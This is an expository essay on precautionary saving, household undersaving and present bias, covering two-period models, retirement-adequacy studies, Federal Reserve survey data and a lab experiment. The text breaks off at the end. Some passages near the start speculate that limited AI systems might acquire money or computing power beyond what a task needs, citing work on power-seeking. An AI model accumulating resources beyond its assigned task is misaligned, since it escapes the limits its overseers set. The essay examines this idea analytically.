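# Why People Save Too Little for Emergencies, and Whether Limited AI Systems Would Do the Same

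## Precautionary saving and the claim that limited agents save more

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income or needs are uncertain. Economists have modeled it formally since the 1960s, mostly for households. A typical case is a family that lives on one wage and might lose it next year. The family has to decide how much to save before it knows whether that will happen. A saved dollar will pay for rent or food if the wage is lost, but will add only a little comfort if it isn't. These savings are the family's buffer, meaning wealth or other resources that an agent keeps to absorb shocks.

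Families make this choice with limited powers of reasoning. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a year, or work out the best response to each possibility. Such limits on an agent's computing, attention, memory or knowledge are called boundedness. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a household or a computer program. It seems reasonable for a bounded agent to keep a larger buffer than a perfect reasoner would, since more events will surprise it. Yet many people appear to keep very small buffers. AI systems are also bounded, so if limits give an agent a reason to stock up, these systems could have a reason to acquire money or computing power beyond what a task needs.

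### Why risk raises saving

The standard analysis goes back to *Saving and Uncertainty* (Leland, 1968). *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) then separated risk to income from risk to the savings themselves. In 1990, Miles Kimball introduced "prudence", a measure of how strongly a person responds to risk by saving.

Prudence is different from risk aversion. A person is averse to risk if their marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, falls as they consume more. A prudent person's marginal utility is also convex, meaning that it falls quickly when consumption is low and more slowly when consumption is high. Suppose one household will consume exactly 1 next year, while its neighbor will consume either 0.7 or 1.3, depending on a coin toss. With the utility function in the next part and a risk aversion of 3, a little extra saving is worth about 43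 percent more, on average, to the neighbor, because the high value of money after a bad toss more than makes up for its low value after a good one. If marginal utility were linear, the two outcomes would average out, and risk would not change saving however much the household disliked it.

In Sandmo's account, when future wages are uncertain, savings are the only certain part of a household's future resources, so saving more raises future consumption in every outcome, including the worst. Kenneth Boulding had remarked that, other things equal, workers in secure jobs would probably save less than workers in insecure ones. Sandmo proved this for people whose aversion to future risk declines as they move consumption from the present to the future.

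### A two-period calculation

A two-period model shows how much each motive contributes. A household has income y₁ now and will have income y₂ later, which it expects to have mean μ and variance σ². The interest rate is zero. The household weights later utility by D, where D = 1 means it cares equally about both periods. Its utility from consuming c is −e^(−ac)/a, where a measures risk aversion. Kimball's measure of prudence also equals a for this function.

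If the household saves s, it consumes y₁ − s now and y₂ + s later. At the best choice of s, the last unit is worth as much now as the household expects it to be worth later, after weighting:

e^(−a(y₁ − s)) = D × E[e^(−a(y₂ + s))]

When later income follows a normal distribution, the expectation on the right equals e^(−a(μ + s) + a²σ²/2). Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for s gives

s = (y₁ − μ)/2 + aσ²/4 + ln(D)/(2a)

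The income term, (y₁ − μ)/2, spreads any expected change in income evenly over the two periods. The risk term, aσ²/4, is precautionary saving. The patience term, ln(D)/(2a), is zero when D = 1 and negative when the household cares less about the later period than the present one. Models of present bias split D into two factors, β and δ. β scales down all later dates equally relative to the present, and δ scales down each further period of delay. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, *Consumption with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion (CARA) Utility*, derive the same risk and patience terms for a household with an infinite horizon.

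Suppose both incomes equal 1, so the income term is zero, and a = 3. A household with σ = 0.3 and D = 1 saves 0.0675, or just under 7 percent of its income. A one-in-ten chance of losing an income of 1 entirely has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a one-in-five chance has one of 0.4. A more worried and less patient household, with σ = 0.4 and D = 0.7, has a risk term of 0.12 and a patience term of about −0.059, so it saves about 0.061.

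The two households save nearly the same amount, though either change alone would have changed saving substantially. Raising σ to 0.4 while leaving D at 1 brings saving to 0.12. Lowering D to 0.7 while leaving σ at 0.3 brings it to 0.008. The two changes would cancel exactly if D were about 0.73. An observer who saw only the savings could not tell the calm, patient household from the anxious, impatient one.

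The σ² in the formula is the variance the household perceives, which may be higher or lower than the variance it actually faces. Most of the dispute about limited agents depends on this difference.

Exponential utility keeps the algebra short, and *Consumption puzzles and precautionary savings* (Caballero, 1990), a well-known study of the subject, uses it. One drawback, described in the Johns Hopkins notes, is that a given risk raises saving by the same number of dollars whether the household is rich or poor. The normal distribution also describes unemployment poorly, because unemployment is a small chance of a large loss. Replacing the normal distribution with a one-in-ten chance of no income at all, with a = 3 and D = 1 as before, raises the precautionary part of saving from 0.0675 to about 0.13, even though the standard deviation is the same. The formula is therefore better for showing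 whether each motive raises or lowers saving than for advising anyone how much to save.

A two-period model also cannot show how large a buffer a household builds over many years. *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth* (Carroll and Kimball, 2006) describes a worker who earns a steady wage but could permanently lose their job at any time. The worker is impatient and, without this risk, would spend at an unsustainable rate. The risk creates a target level of resources. Below the target, fear of losing the wage keeps spending below income, so wealth grows. Above it, impatience pushes spending above income, so wealth shrinks. The buffer settles where fear and impatience balance, and a change in either one changes the buffer's size.

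### The argument from limits to larger reserves

The argument that limited agents should save more has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent with limited foresight meets more events that it did not plan for than a perfect reasoner does.
2. The agent knows this about itself.
3. The agent is prudent.
4. It therefore keeps a larger buffer than a perfect reasoner with the same income and preferences.

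In the formula, an agent's limits raise only the perceived variance. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 with D = 1 increases saving by more than three quarters. This version of the argument for households is a reconstruction, but several authors have defended parts of it or similar arguments.

*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) offers the best defense of the premises about foresight and self-knowledge. The paper is about environmental policy, but its reasoning also applies to saving. People cannot list every relevant possibility, so any calculation of costs and benefits leaves some out, but people can learn that this happens. Someone who has been surprised repeatedly has the same kind of evidence for further surprises as for tomorrow's sunrise. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that covers only the known risks will make poorly understood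 options look better than they are, and a rule of extra caution can correct the error.

Grant and Quiggin also point out that, within the agent's own model of its situation, the extra caution such a rule calls for can never improve the expected result and may worsen it, because the model omits the events that the caution is for. A household that budgets carefully for every risk it can name will find no reason in that budget to hold a further reserve. It has to justify the reserve by its record of past surprises instead.

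A household that does not allow for its limited foresight will save less because of it. Suppose the true σ is 0.3, but the household overlooks some of what could happen and perceives only 0.2. Its precautionary saving falls from 0.0675 to 0.03. Limited foresight therefore raises saving only in an agent that allows for it, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about self-knowledge.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, come closest to making the argument about AI. They compare two travelers on their way to an airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money lets that traveler change plans after an event that nobody foresaw. Similarly, chess players in the opening and middle game cannot calculate through to checkmate, so they take control of the center, which helps against most of what an opponent might do. In the endgame,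 with few pieces left, they can often aim directly at mate. On this view, the less an agent can foresee, the more it should invest in being well placed. Levinstein and Rushing do not conclude that an AI system would hoard, because what makes an agent well placed depends on its goal and its other abilities. For example, a traveler with a reliable car has little use for taxi money.

*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models an agent that can value a gamble only if the gamble has at most N different outcomes. A "cautious" agent values a more complicated gamble as if it were the best simple gamble that never pays more than the real one. For example, suppose an asset returns between 0.8 and 1.2 times the investment, with every value equally likely, and the agent can handle two outcomes. If it splits the range in the middle, it treats every return in the lower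 half as 0.8 and every return in the upper half as 1.0, so it perceives an average return of 0.9 when the true average is 1.0. Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, for agents with constant relative risk aversion of at least 1, a cautious agent with limited capacity saves more in total than an agent with unlimited capacity and puts a larger share of its savings in a safe asset. Relative risk aversion measures distaste for risks that are a given fraction of a person's resources.

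This supports the claim, though it concerns uncertain returns on savings, while the family in the opening example is worried about its wage. Sandmo's work explains why the difference matters. Alfred Marshall had blamed the thriftlessness of earlier times on insecurity, because a peasant who watched stronger men carry off a neighbor's savings learned to spend while he could. When savings are at risk, putting more aside exposes more to loss, which discourages saving, but the danger of ending up with very little encourages it. Sandmo found that, with constant relative risk aversion, the second effect is stronger if the coefficient is above 1 and weaker if it is below. Valenzuela-Stookey's proof relies on a threshold at the same value. An agent less averse to risk than that could respond to an investment with unclear returns by spending its money now.

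The result also depends on the agent being cautious, which its limits do not guarantee. Valenzuela-Stookey describes a "reckless" agent with the same limits that rounds up where the cautious agent rounds down, so it overvalues risky assets. If the agents rounded future wages this way, the two-period formula implies that rounding down by 0.1 would raise saving by 0.05, and rounding up by 0.1 would lower it by the same amount.

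The premise about prudence has stronger support, at least for people, who save more when they can see that their income has become less safe. Carroll and Kimball describe a natural experiment that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln studied in East Germany. Before the Berlin Wall fell, civil servants there faced about as much income risk as everyone else. Afterwards most jobs became much riskier, but civil servants got essentially risk-free posts in the new government. Saving rates rose sharply among most East Germans but not among the civil servants.

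### The objection from household behavior

People are clearly limited agents, so by the argument above we would expect them to keep large emergency reserves. Many households seem to keep small ones. If so, either people don't meet one of the argument's premises, or their limits have another effect that cancels the extra caution.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing how much people say they dislike risk with how much they save. Carroll and Kimball cite a survey that offered older Americans hypothetical gambles over their lifetime income. The answers implied a median relative risk aversion of 6.3. Gourinchas and Parker used a life-cycle model, which computes the best saving at each age given income and risk, and found that it fit people's actual spending when relative risk aversion was about 1.4. When consumption is close to 1, relative risk aversion is close to the a of the two-period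 formula. With σ = 0.3, the formula then gives precautionary saving of about 0.14 for the survey answers and about 0.03 for the fitted value.

Carroll and Kimball call the gap between stated and fitted risk aversion unresolved, and it is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. People's answers about imaginary gambles may not reflect what they want when real money is involved. The fitted figure also depends on how much income risk the model assumes, and later work suggested that the usual estimates of lasting income shocks could be up to 50 percent too high. Correcting them would raise the fitted risk aversion and narrow the gap. Direct measurements of precautionary saving also disagree. One study of Italian households attributed only a few percent of wealth to precaution, while two American studies put the share between 20 and 50 percent. Carroll and Kimball think this spread is too wide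 to reflect real differences in behavior.

The objection does not need exact figures, however, because the argument holds everything fixed except perceived risk. A mind with limited foresight may also find the future vague and give it less weight, or attend to this week's bills and forget the boiler. Such effects lower D or the perceived σ², and the earlier numbers show that a moderate drop in D is enough to cancel a large increase in worry. Limits could therefore raise the precautionary motive, as the argument claims, and still leave the household with less savings.

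That depends first on whether people undersave at all. Undersaving means holding less than some benchmark, such as a model's optimum or the person's own plan. The household that saves 0.061 is making an error if it would endorse D = 1 on reflection and keeps failing to act on it, but not if D = 0.7 is what it really wants. Even where a shortfall is real, the cause may be low income rather than boundedness.

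AI systems may not share the limits that drain household savings. A program can be bad at foreseeing events without being tempted to buy things. Its poor foresight would still be a reason to hold larger reserves, with less to counteract it. A language model, however, learns from text by people who have both failings. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cautiously supports the idea that money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal. But the formal argument for accumulation examined in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is about agents that choose optimally, which no existing system does.

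Training could also change how much a limited AI system saves. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behavior toward actions that earned more reward, so a system that repeatedly loses reward by running out of a resource should learn to keep more of it in reserve. This works only if shortages occur during training. A system that never experienced a rare, severe shortage in training would have had no more practice preparing for one than a household whose earner has never been out of work.

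## Whether households hold too little

Households save for both retirement and emergencies, and each purpose has its own benchmark. Retirement wealth has to last for decades after wages stop, and economists compare it with the optimum from a life-cycle model or with the income needed to maintain the household's earlier standard of living. An emergency buffer has to pay for a boiler repair or a few months without work, and the usual benchmark is a rule of thumb, such as three months of expenses. A household can meet one benchmark and miss the other. For example, a couple with a paid-off house and a pension may still struggle to find $2,000 in a week.

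### A separate target for each household

The best-known evidence that Americans save enough for retirement comes from *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?* (Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun, 2006). The paper uses data on 6,322 households from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans who were 51 to 61 years old in 1992, together with Social Security records covering 41 years of earnings.

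Earlier studies did not judge individual households. *The Adequacy of Household Saving* (Engen, Gale and Uccello, 1999) simulated the spread of wealth that a life-cycle model predicts for representative types of household. In a model with risk, households of the same type end up with different amounts even if they all choose perfectly, because some have worse luck with their wages. A household with less wealth than is typical for its type may therefore have been unlucky rather than careless. Scholz and colleagues dealt with this problem by computing a wealth target for each household from its own earnings history.

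Households in their model care about spending per person, adjusted for the number of adults and children at home. They discount each future year by a factor δ of 0.96, have a relative risk aversion of 3 and earn 4 percent a year above inflation on their savings. Their wages are uncertain until they retire, on a date they know in advance. After that, their medical bills and lifespans are uncertain. They pay progressive taxes, expect Social Security and any employer pension, and cannot end a year in debt. Means-tested benefits, which go only to people with little income and few assets, keep them above a minimum.

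The researchers solved the model backward. At age 100, the last possible year of life, a household spends everything it has. Given the value of each level of wealth at 100, a computer can find the best split between spending and saving at 99 for every combination of wealth, past earnings, medical costs and which spouses are alive. Repeating this step back to the first year of work produces a rule for how much to save in any situation. The researchers then started each household with nothing and applied the rule to its actual earnings, year by year, to find the wealth it should have had by 1992.

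Only 15.6 percent of households had less than their target. The median target was $63,116 and the median household held $102,600. Both figures exclude Social Security and traditional pensions. Half of the households below target were short by $5,260 or less. The share below target was 30 percent in the tenth of households with the lowest lifetime earnings and 5 percent in the highest tenth, but marital status explained most of this difference. Single people missed their targets more often and earned less. After the researchers controlled for marital status and other traits, lifetime earnings had no significant effect.

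The model's predictions also accounted for 86 percent of the variation in wealth between households. Scholz and colleagues compared this with a rule under which everyone saves the same share of income each year. With the best-fitting share, 14.7 percent, the rule accounted for only 15.5 percent of the variation.

Scholz and Seshadri (2008), in *Are All Americans Saving Optimally for Retirement?*, repeated the exercise with data from 2004 and a wider range of birth years. They found that only 3.6 percent of households were below target, though the share was 10.2 percent in the youngest group, born between 1948 and 1953. They described the results as preliminary, and the timing probably made households look better prepared. These studies count home equity as wealth, and American home prices had risen by 27 percent between 2001 and 2004, so some households may have reached their targets because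 their houses gained value and not because they had saved more.

### The National Retirement Risk Index

*The National Retirement Risk Index*, which the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College updates every three years, gives a much gloomier estimate. In the 2024 edition, Yin, Chen and Munnell used the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances to estimate that 39 percent of working-age households were at risk of a lower standard of living in retirement, down from 47 percent in 2019. This estimate predates the survey's next round, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, which the Federal Reserve released in October 2026.

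The index relies on replacement rates, which measure a household's retirement income as a share of its income before retirement. The center projects this rate for each household, assuming that low earners retire at 62, middle earners at 66 and high earners at 67. It also assumes that households turn all their savings into a lifelong income that keeps up with inflation, and that homeowners borrow against their houses through reverse mortgages. It then calculates a target rate that would let the household keep consuming as much as before. A household counts as at risk if its projected rate is more than 10 percent below its target. With a target of 75 percent, for example, a household with a projected rate of 70 percent would not be at risk, but one with a projected rate of 65 percent would be.

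Changes in the index can have little to do with thrift. House prices rose by about 22 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2022, which was the largest single cause of the index's improvement. The share of homeowners at risk fell by 10 percentage points, while the share of renters at risk barely changed. Stock market gains and pandemic savings, which government payments had boosted, also helped.

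When people retire also matters. An older Center for Retirement Research brief, *How Would More Saving Affect the National Retirement Risk Index?*, written when the index stood at 50 percent, estimated that the share at risk would fall only modestly if eligible workers put another 5 percent of their pay into workplace retirement accounts. Saving more and working two years longer together would cut it to about 25 percent.

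### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap arises because the researchers studied different households. Scholz and colleagues looked at one generation shortly before retirement, while the center makes projections for working households of all ages, many of which have decades left to save. The two research groups also make different assumptions about what households want and can expect.

Children make a large difference. Scholz and Seshadri object that replacement rates ignore them. In the 2006 model, a household that spends c in a year gets utility of n × U(c/n), where U is the utility function and n measures the household's size:

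n = (adults + 0.7 × children)^0.7

For a couple with two children at home, n is about 2.36, and it falls to about 1.62 when the children leave. The return on savings almost exactly offsets the discounting, since 0.96 × 1.04 is close to 1, so a household that faced no risk would keep c/n roughly steady. Its total spending would therefore drop by about 31 percent when the children left.

Suppose a couple earns 100 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years in retirement, with no interest, risk or Social Security. If it ignored its children's needs, it would spend 67 every year and retire with 1,333. If two children live at home for the first half of its working life, then under the model's formula it spends 84 a year while they are there and 58 a year afterward, and retires with about 1,160. The gap is wider ten years before retirement, when the couple should have about 740 instead of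 1,000. An observer who applied the higher figure would wrongly conclude that the couple was falling behind.

The lower target is right only if parents cut their spending once their children leave. A couple that went on spending 84 a year would retire with about 640, enough for less than eight years at that level. The dispute is partly about what parents do with the money they no longer spend on children. Jonathan Skinner's review of the debate, *Are You Sure You're Saving Enough for Retirement?* (2007), also treated children as an important part of the disagreement, and pointed to medical costs in old age as a reason to save more. The effect of children should also be smaller for generations that have fewer of them. In the 1992 survey, married couples in the lowest tenth of lifetime earnings had 5.3 children on average, and those in the highest tenth had 3.2.

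The two approaches also differ on spending during retirement. The center's targets assume that people want to consume as much after retiring as before. In the 2006 model, the chance of dying gives people a reason to spend earlier. With a 5 percent yearly risk of death and no medical bills, a single retiree in the model would plan to cut spending by a little under 2 percent a year. Many real retirees spend their savings more slowly than such models predict.

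Means-tested benefits lower the targets of the poorest households. In the 2006 model, each dollar of income or savings reduces these benefits by a dollar. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $9,000 a year and a retired household receives $7,000 from Social Security. The first $2,000 it draws from savings each year only replaces benefits it would have received anyway, so it gains little by saving unless it can save well beyond that. This is one reason the median target in the lowest tenth of earners was just $2,050. A household can therefore be poor, expect to remain poor, and still count as saving optimally. Anyone who defines "enough" as a decent standard of living will judge the same data differently.

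Using each household's own earnings also had a large effect. In a variant of the model, the researchers assumed that all households of the same type, such as married couples with one earner and no college degree, expected the same basic level of earnings. The share of households below target rose from 15.6 to 35.1 percent, and their median shortfall rose to more than $30,000. The center's index now uses hundreds of targets, up from 12 in an earlier version, but the center still sets them by household type.

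Both sides count home equity, which makes their estimates more optimistic. When Scholz and colleagues left out half of each household's home equity, the share below target rose to about 39 percent. Engen, Gale and Uccello argued for including much of it, partly because it makes sense to sell a house last, so older people staying in their homes does not show that they would never use the money. But the center describes its own 39 percent as a lower bound, because few retirees take out reverse mortgages. It cites an estimate by the investment company Vanguard that at least 70 percent of households would fall short without their home equity.

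Scholz and colleagues also changed their assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Households below target | Median shortfall among them | Variation in wealth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | $5,260 | 86.0% |
| No discounting of later years (δ = 1) | 21.1% | $5,483 | 87.7% |
| Heavier discounting (δ = 0.93) | 11.9% | $5,919 | 83.6% |
| Relative risk aversion of 1.5 | 11.8% | $4,699 | 91.9% |
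| Relative risk aversion of 5 | 31.6% | $9,087 | 85.9% |
| Return on savings of 7% | 35.9% | $15,955 | 76.7% |
| Longer-lasting earnings shocks | 25.8% | $16,103 | 69.1% |
| A 5% chance of four years of $60,000 medical bills | 20.5% | $4,800 | 85.1% |
| Same basic earnings expected within each type | 35.1% | $30,411 | 45.2% |

Under all of these assumptions, most households are at or above their targets. But the share below target varies by a factor of three, and it rises substantially with risk aversion. The survey of lifetime gambles in the previous section implied a median risk aversion of 6.3, higher than any value in the table. If people's answers to that survey reflect what they really want, more households are undersaving by the model's standard than the original result suggests.

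### What a good fit can show

A life-cycle study is circular if economists choose preferences that make the model match people's wealth, then treat the match as evidence that people have chosen well. Scholz and colleagues avoided the plainest form of this mistake by taking δ and risk aversion from the range used in earlier studies. They did not fit these values to the wealth data because that would have taken too much computing. Their model also accounted for 22.6 percent of the variation in how households' wealth changed between 1992 and 2000, compared with 3.8 percent for a regression on earnings and household characteristics.

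The close fit is still weak evidence that people save the right amount. The 86 percent figure comes from a regression, which measures how well predicted wealth tracks differences in actual wealth. If every household had half as much wealth, the regression would explain exactly as much of the variation, but far more households would be below target. In the table, the model fits almost equally well with a risk aversion of 3 or 5 (86.0 and 85.9 percent), but the share of households below target is twice as high with one as with the other, and the fit can't be used to determine which share is right.

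A few very rich households also strongly influence a regression of this kind, since the top 1 percent of the sample held about 17 percent of its wealth. The model could therefore fit well overall but describe the savings of poorer households badly.

Even households that hold the right amount of wealth may not have reached it by reasoning. Social Security takes contributions from wages whether or not a worker thinks about old age, and a mortgage requires a homeowner to build up equity. For the bottom 30 percent of lifetime earners, Social Security was worth more than pensions and private savings combined. Someone with poor foresight could reach retirement reasonably well prepared because employers and governments had done most of the planning. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that people could be preparing badly and that the model could be wrong in a way that happens to hide it.

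Many households in the study also held considerably more than their targets. People who expected to leave large inheritances had bigger surpluses, which may explain some of this. The researchers could not tell whether the rest came from fear of cuts to Social Security, from something missing in the model, or from saving too much. If the government cut Social Security benefits by a quarter, 37 percent of the same households would be below target.

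People rate their own saving less favorably than the model's results would suggest. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, only 35 percent of adults who had not retired thought their retirement saving was on track, though the share was 53 percent among those aged 60 or over. Respondents decided for themselves what "on track" meant, so their answers are closer to a comparison with their own plans than with any optimum. Retired people seem more content. Scholz and Seshadri report that 19 percent of retired households considered their retirement years worse than the years before, and 9 percent found retirement not at all satisfying.

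### Cash for emergencies

The same survey is the main source on emergency savings in the United States. Nearly 13,000 adults took part in October 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed survey*, and the Federal Reserve published the results in its *Savings and Investments* chapter in May 2026. Sixty-three percent said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash, savings or a credit card paid off at the next statement.

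Some of the other 37 percent have $400 but would rather borrow and keep their cash for something else. When the Federal Reserve asked for the largest expense that people could meet from savings alone, 70 percent named $500 or more, while 18 percent could not have met an expense of even $100. Only 12 percent of adults said that they could not pay the $400 by any means.

Covering a job loss requires more savings. Fifty-five percent of adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021. Another 15 percent could have covered three months by borrowing, selling assets or using other savings, and the remaining 30 percent could not have covered them. The share with a three-month fund was 21 percent among families with incomes below $25,000 and 75 percent among those with $100,000 or more. It was 37 percent among adults under 30 and 71 percent among those aged 60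 and over.

Three months of expenses is a rule of thumb, and the two-period model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how far above or below it the best amount could be. If a household earns 1 this year, has a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing next year, cares equally about both years and has a risk aversion of 3, it should save 0.18 of a year's income, or about two months' worth. If unemployment benefits or a partner's wage would replace half of the lost income, the right amount falls to 0.05, or less than three weeks' worth. With a risk aversion of 5 and nothing to replace the wage, it rises to 0.28, or more than three months' worth.

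Insurance reduces the need for a buffer proportionally more than it reduces the loss. In this example, replacing half of the lost income cuts the precautionary part of saving by about four-fifths, from 0.13 to 0.025. A household with a small buffer may therefore have good protection from other sources. But the calculation covers only wages, and a household also needs money for repairs and medical bills.

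Low income clearly explains some of the small buffers. Among people who never had money left over at the end of the month, 13 percent had a three-month fund, compared with 86 percent of those who always did. This gap does not show which causes which, since careful savers also tend to have money left over. Poverty is much less likely to explain why a quarter of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more had no such fund. Some of them may have other assets or credit to fall back on. If the rest want a reserve but keep failing to build one, they are saving too little by their own standard.

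### A laboratory test

In surveys, income risk is hard to separate from everything else that affects saving. Duffy and Orland (2025), in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, controlled income risk in a laboratory. Each of 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, played through 30 "lives" of three periods, receiving a random income in each period. In the first two periods, the student chose how much to consume and how much to save or borrow at zero interest. In the third, everything left was consumed automatically. A formula converted consumption into real money, with each extra unit worth less than the one before, so prudent choices paid more on average.

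The experiment had a 2×2 design that varied whether income was risky or fairly safe and whether students could borrow in the second period. Income always averaged 70, but it ranged from 35 to 105 for 100 of the students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50. Each student played 15 lives both with and without the option to borrow, and knew the rule from the start. In theory, people who know they will be unable to borrow later should save more in the first period.

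As predicted, students with risky incomes saved more in the first period, by 7.2 units when they could borrow later and by 7.5 when they could not. The optimal rule implies differences of only about 4 to 4.5 units at the average income, so the students responded to risk more strongly than the theory required. Those with risky incomes also saved more in the second period, though one of the differences was not statistically clear.

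The future borrowing limit did not have the predicted effect. Students saved slightly less in the first period when they knew they would be unable to borrow, although the difference was not significant. Duffy and Orland think an aversion to debt helps explain this, since a ban on borrowing changes little for people who already avoid it. Students borrowed only 52 to 63 percent of the time when borrowing was the best choice, but saved 69 to 85 percent of the time when saving was.

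The failure to find an effect is only weak evidence against one, because the experiment was poorly suited to detecting it. The optimal rule implies that the borrowing limit should have raised first-period saving by about 1 unit with risky incomes and by less than half a unit with safe ones. The researchers calculated in advance that detecting such a change reliably would require far more students than they could afford.

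In most versions of the experiment, students saved more than the optimum. The excess was largest in the second period, when average saving reached as much as five times the predicted amount. Students who scored higher on a short reasoning test with tempting wrong answers made smaller mistakes, but lower scorers erred in both directions and did not save significantly less overall. Practice reduced the size of the mistakes by roughly 13 to 26 percent over 15 lives.

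This result suggests that difficulty with the calculation does not by itself make people save too little. But the experiment also removed many other obstacles that households face. Students knew the full range of possible incomes, the periods were minutes apart, and there was nothing tempting to buy. Mistakes also cost little, between 2 and 17 cents on average in the first period. So the experiment supports the premise that people are prudent, but it does not test how they prepare for events they have failed to imagine.

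Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Duffy and Orland review a 2025 study in which Jappelli and Pistaferri found that people's target wealth rises about one-for-one with their long-run income, as the buffer model in the previous section predicts. But an earlier study, which Jappelli also worked on, rejected the model's predictions using Italian data. In 2015, Fulford found that income uncertainty had no effect on how much households kept in liquid savings, which they can spend at short notice. Households seemed more concerned about sudden expenses.

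### How much wealth is precautionary

The estimates of precautionary wealth in the previous section ranged from a few percent to 50 percent of all wealth, and later American research supports the lower part of that range. Kennickell and Lusardi (2004) used a survey that asked people directly how much they wanted to keep for emergencies, and the answers came to about 8 percent of total wealth. Hurst, Lusardi, Kennickell and Torralba (2010) traced many of the high estimates to business owners. Owners have unusually risky incomes and hold a lot of wealth for other reasons, so mixing them with employees makes income risk look more important than it is. Analyzing the two groups separately brought the precautionary share below 10 percent.

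People can prepare for emergencies and still have a share this small. In the 1992 retirement data, median yearly earnings were $28,976, so three months of earnings came to about $7,200, or 7 percent of the median net worth of $102,600. A household with a full three-month fund could therefore have a precautionary share close to the one Kennickell and Lusardi found.

A family can have enough wealth to be on target for retirement and still have no cash ready for an emergency such as a broken boiler. Scholz and colleagues call a median shortfall of $5,260 small, and it is small compared with the cost of retirement, but it equals almost three-quarters of a three-month emergency fund. Their measure of wealth also includes houses and retirement accounts, which are slow or costly to turn into cash. And working households in their model face no medical bills or other sudden expenses, which Fulford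 found to matter more for liquid savings than uncertain income does.

Some households use their retirement savings as a buffer. According to the Federal Reserve, 14 percent of adults who had not retired borrowed from their retirement accounts, cashed them out or reduced their contributions during the previous year. Among those who had lost a job, 9 percent cashed out, compared with 4 percent of everyone who had not retired. Counting only money set aside for emergencies understates what people can use, though taking money out early leaves them with less for retirement.

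Americans born before 1954 show little sign of a widespread shortfall in total wealth, at least by the standard of a life-cycle model. The evidence of a shortfall in ready cash is stronger. Three in ten adults could not get through three months without their main income, even by borrowing or selling things, and spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out, although recipients know the date in advance. Scholz and colleagues calculated the best level of retirement wealth for each household, but no study described here has done the same for emergency savings, so we don't know how many of these people hold less than an ideal reasoner would in their place.

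## Present bias and how it drains savings

Present bias is the tendency to give the present extra weight compared with every later date. It can lead people to spend the money they can easily reach while the value of their houses and retirement accounts keeps growing. This may help explain why some households with enough total wealth have so little ready cash.

Economists usually model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of later ones. In 1997, David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the choices of a single person. Someone deciding today gives the utility of today and each later period these weights:

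1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here β and δ are the two factors that made up D in the two-period model. When β is 1, the person discounts at a constant rate, which economists call exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the weight falls more steeply from today to tomorrow than from any later day to the next.

### A plan that changes when the date arrives

Suppose someone has $3,000 to live on for three months and earns no interest. Their utility each month is the logarithm of what they spend that month, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. In the first month, they give the three months' utility weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic utility, people divide money in proportion to the weights, so this person spends $1,500 in the first month and plans to spend $750 in each of the other two.

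When the second month becomes the present, the weights on the two remaining months are 1 and 0.5, so the person spends $1,000 and leaves $500 for the third month, a third less than planned. The person spends more than planned despite having no unexpected bill and no new information. If asked before the first month began, when all three months were in the future, the person would have chosen to spend $1,000 in each.

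A person who is impatient but not present-biased, with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5, would spend $1,714, then $857, then $429. They would reach the third month with even less money than the present-biased person. But they would have followed their original plan exactly, whereas the present-biased person saves less than they planned to.

In *Present Bias and Discount Rate Risk*, Lochstoer, Lundeby and Tancheva compared survey answers about expected spending growth with actual spending growth. They found that real people also spend more than they expect to, especially in bad times. Present bias predicts this, though people who misjudge their future needs would show a similar gap.

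### Wealth in the house and debt on the card

Many households seem patient when they build long-term wealth but impatient when they borrow on credit cards. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, measured this with the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances from 1995 to 2013. They studied households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. Half of those aged 51 to 60 carried high-interest card debt from one month to the next, yet the households with this debt had average net wealth of 4.65 times the average income for their age. Across the sample, more than 80 percent of wealth was in homes, retirement accounts and vehicles.

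The researchers built a life-cycle model with one liquid and one illiquid asset. Cash savings earn about 2 percent a year above inflation, and card debt costs about 11 percent. The illiquid asset gives its owner consumption worth 5 percent of its value each year, much as a house provides shelter. Under their formula, turning it into cash costs 44 percent of its value at age 30 and 25 percent at age 50.

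They then simulated 10,000 households and searched for the β, δ and relative risk aversion that best reproduced 16 averages from the survey. These were the share of households with card debt, the average debt, the wealth of households with debt and the wealth of those without, each for four age groups. The best fit had a β of 0.53, a δ of 0.99 and a relative risk aversion of 1.9.

With these values, a household has little reason to hold cash and good reason to own a house. If it expects to consume the same amount every year, a dollar saved in cash for one year is worth 0.53 × 0.99 × 1.02, or about 54 cents, to it today. It would save that dollar only if it expected to need money almost twice as badly next year. A dollar that earns 5 percent for 30 years is worth about $1.69 today, because β discounts it only once, however long the wait. At that return, the household breaks even after about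 16 years.

The money has to stay invested for this to work, and the cost of cashing in the asset helps keep it there. In the simulations, households put extra money into the illiquid asset in good years. In other years they run down their cash, and many borrow at 11 percent. A dollar of card debt due next year feels like only about 58 cents when they borrow it. As a result, households have very little cash set aside most of the time, whether or not they foresee their own overspending.

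An exponential model fits the data much less well:

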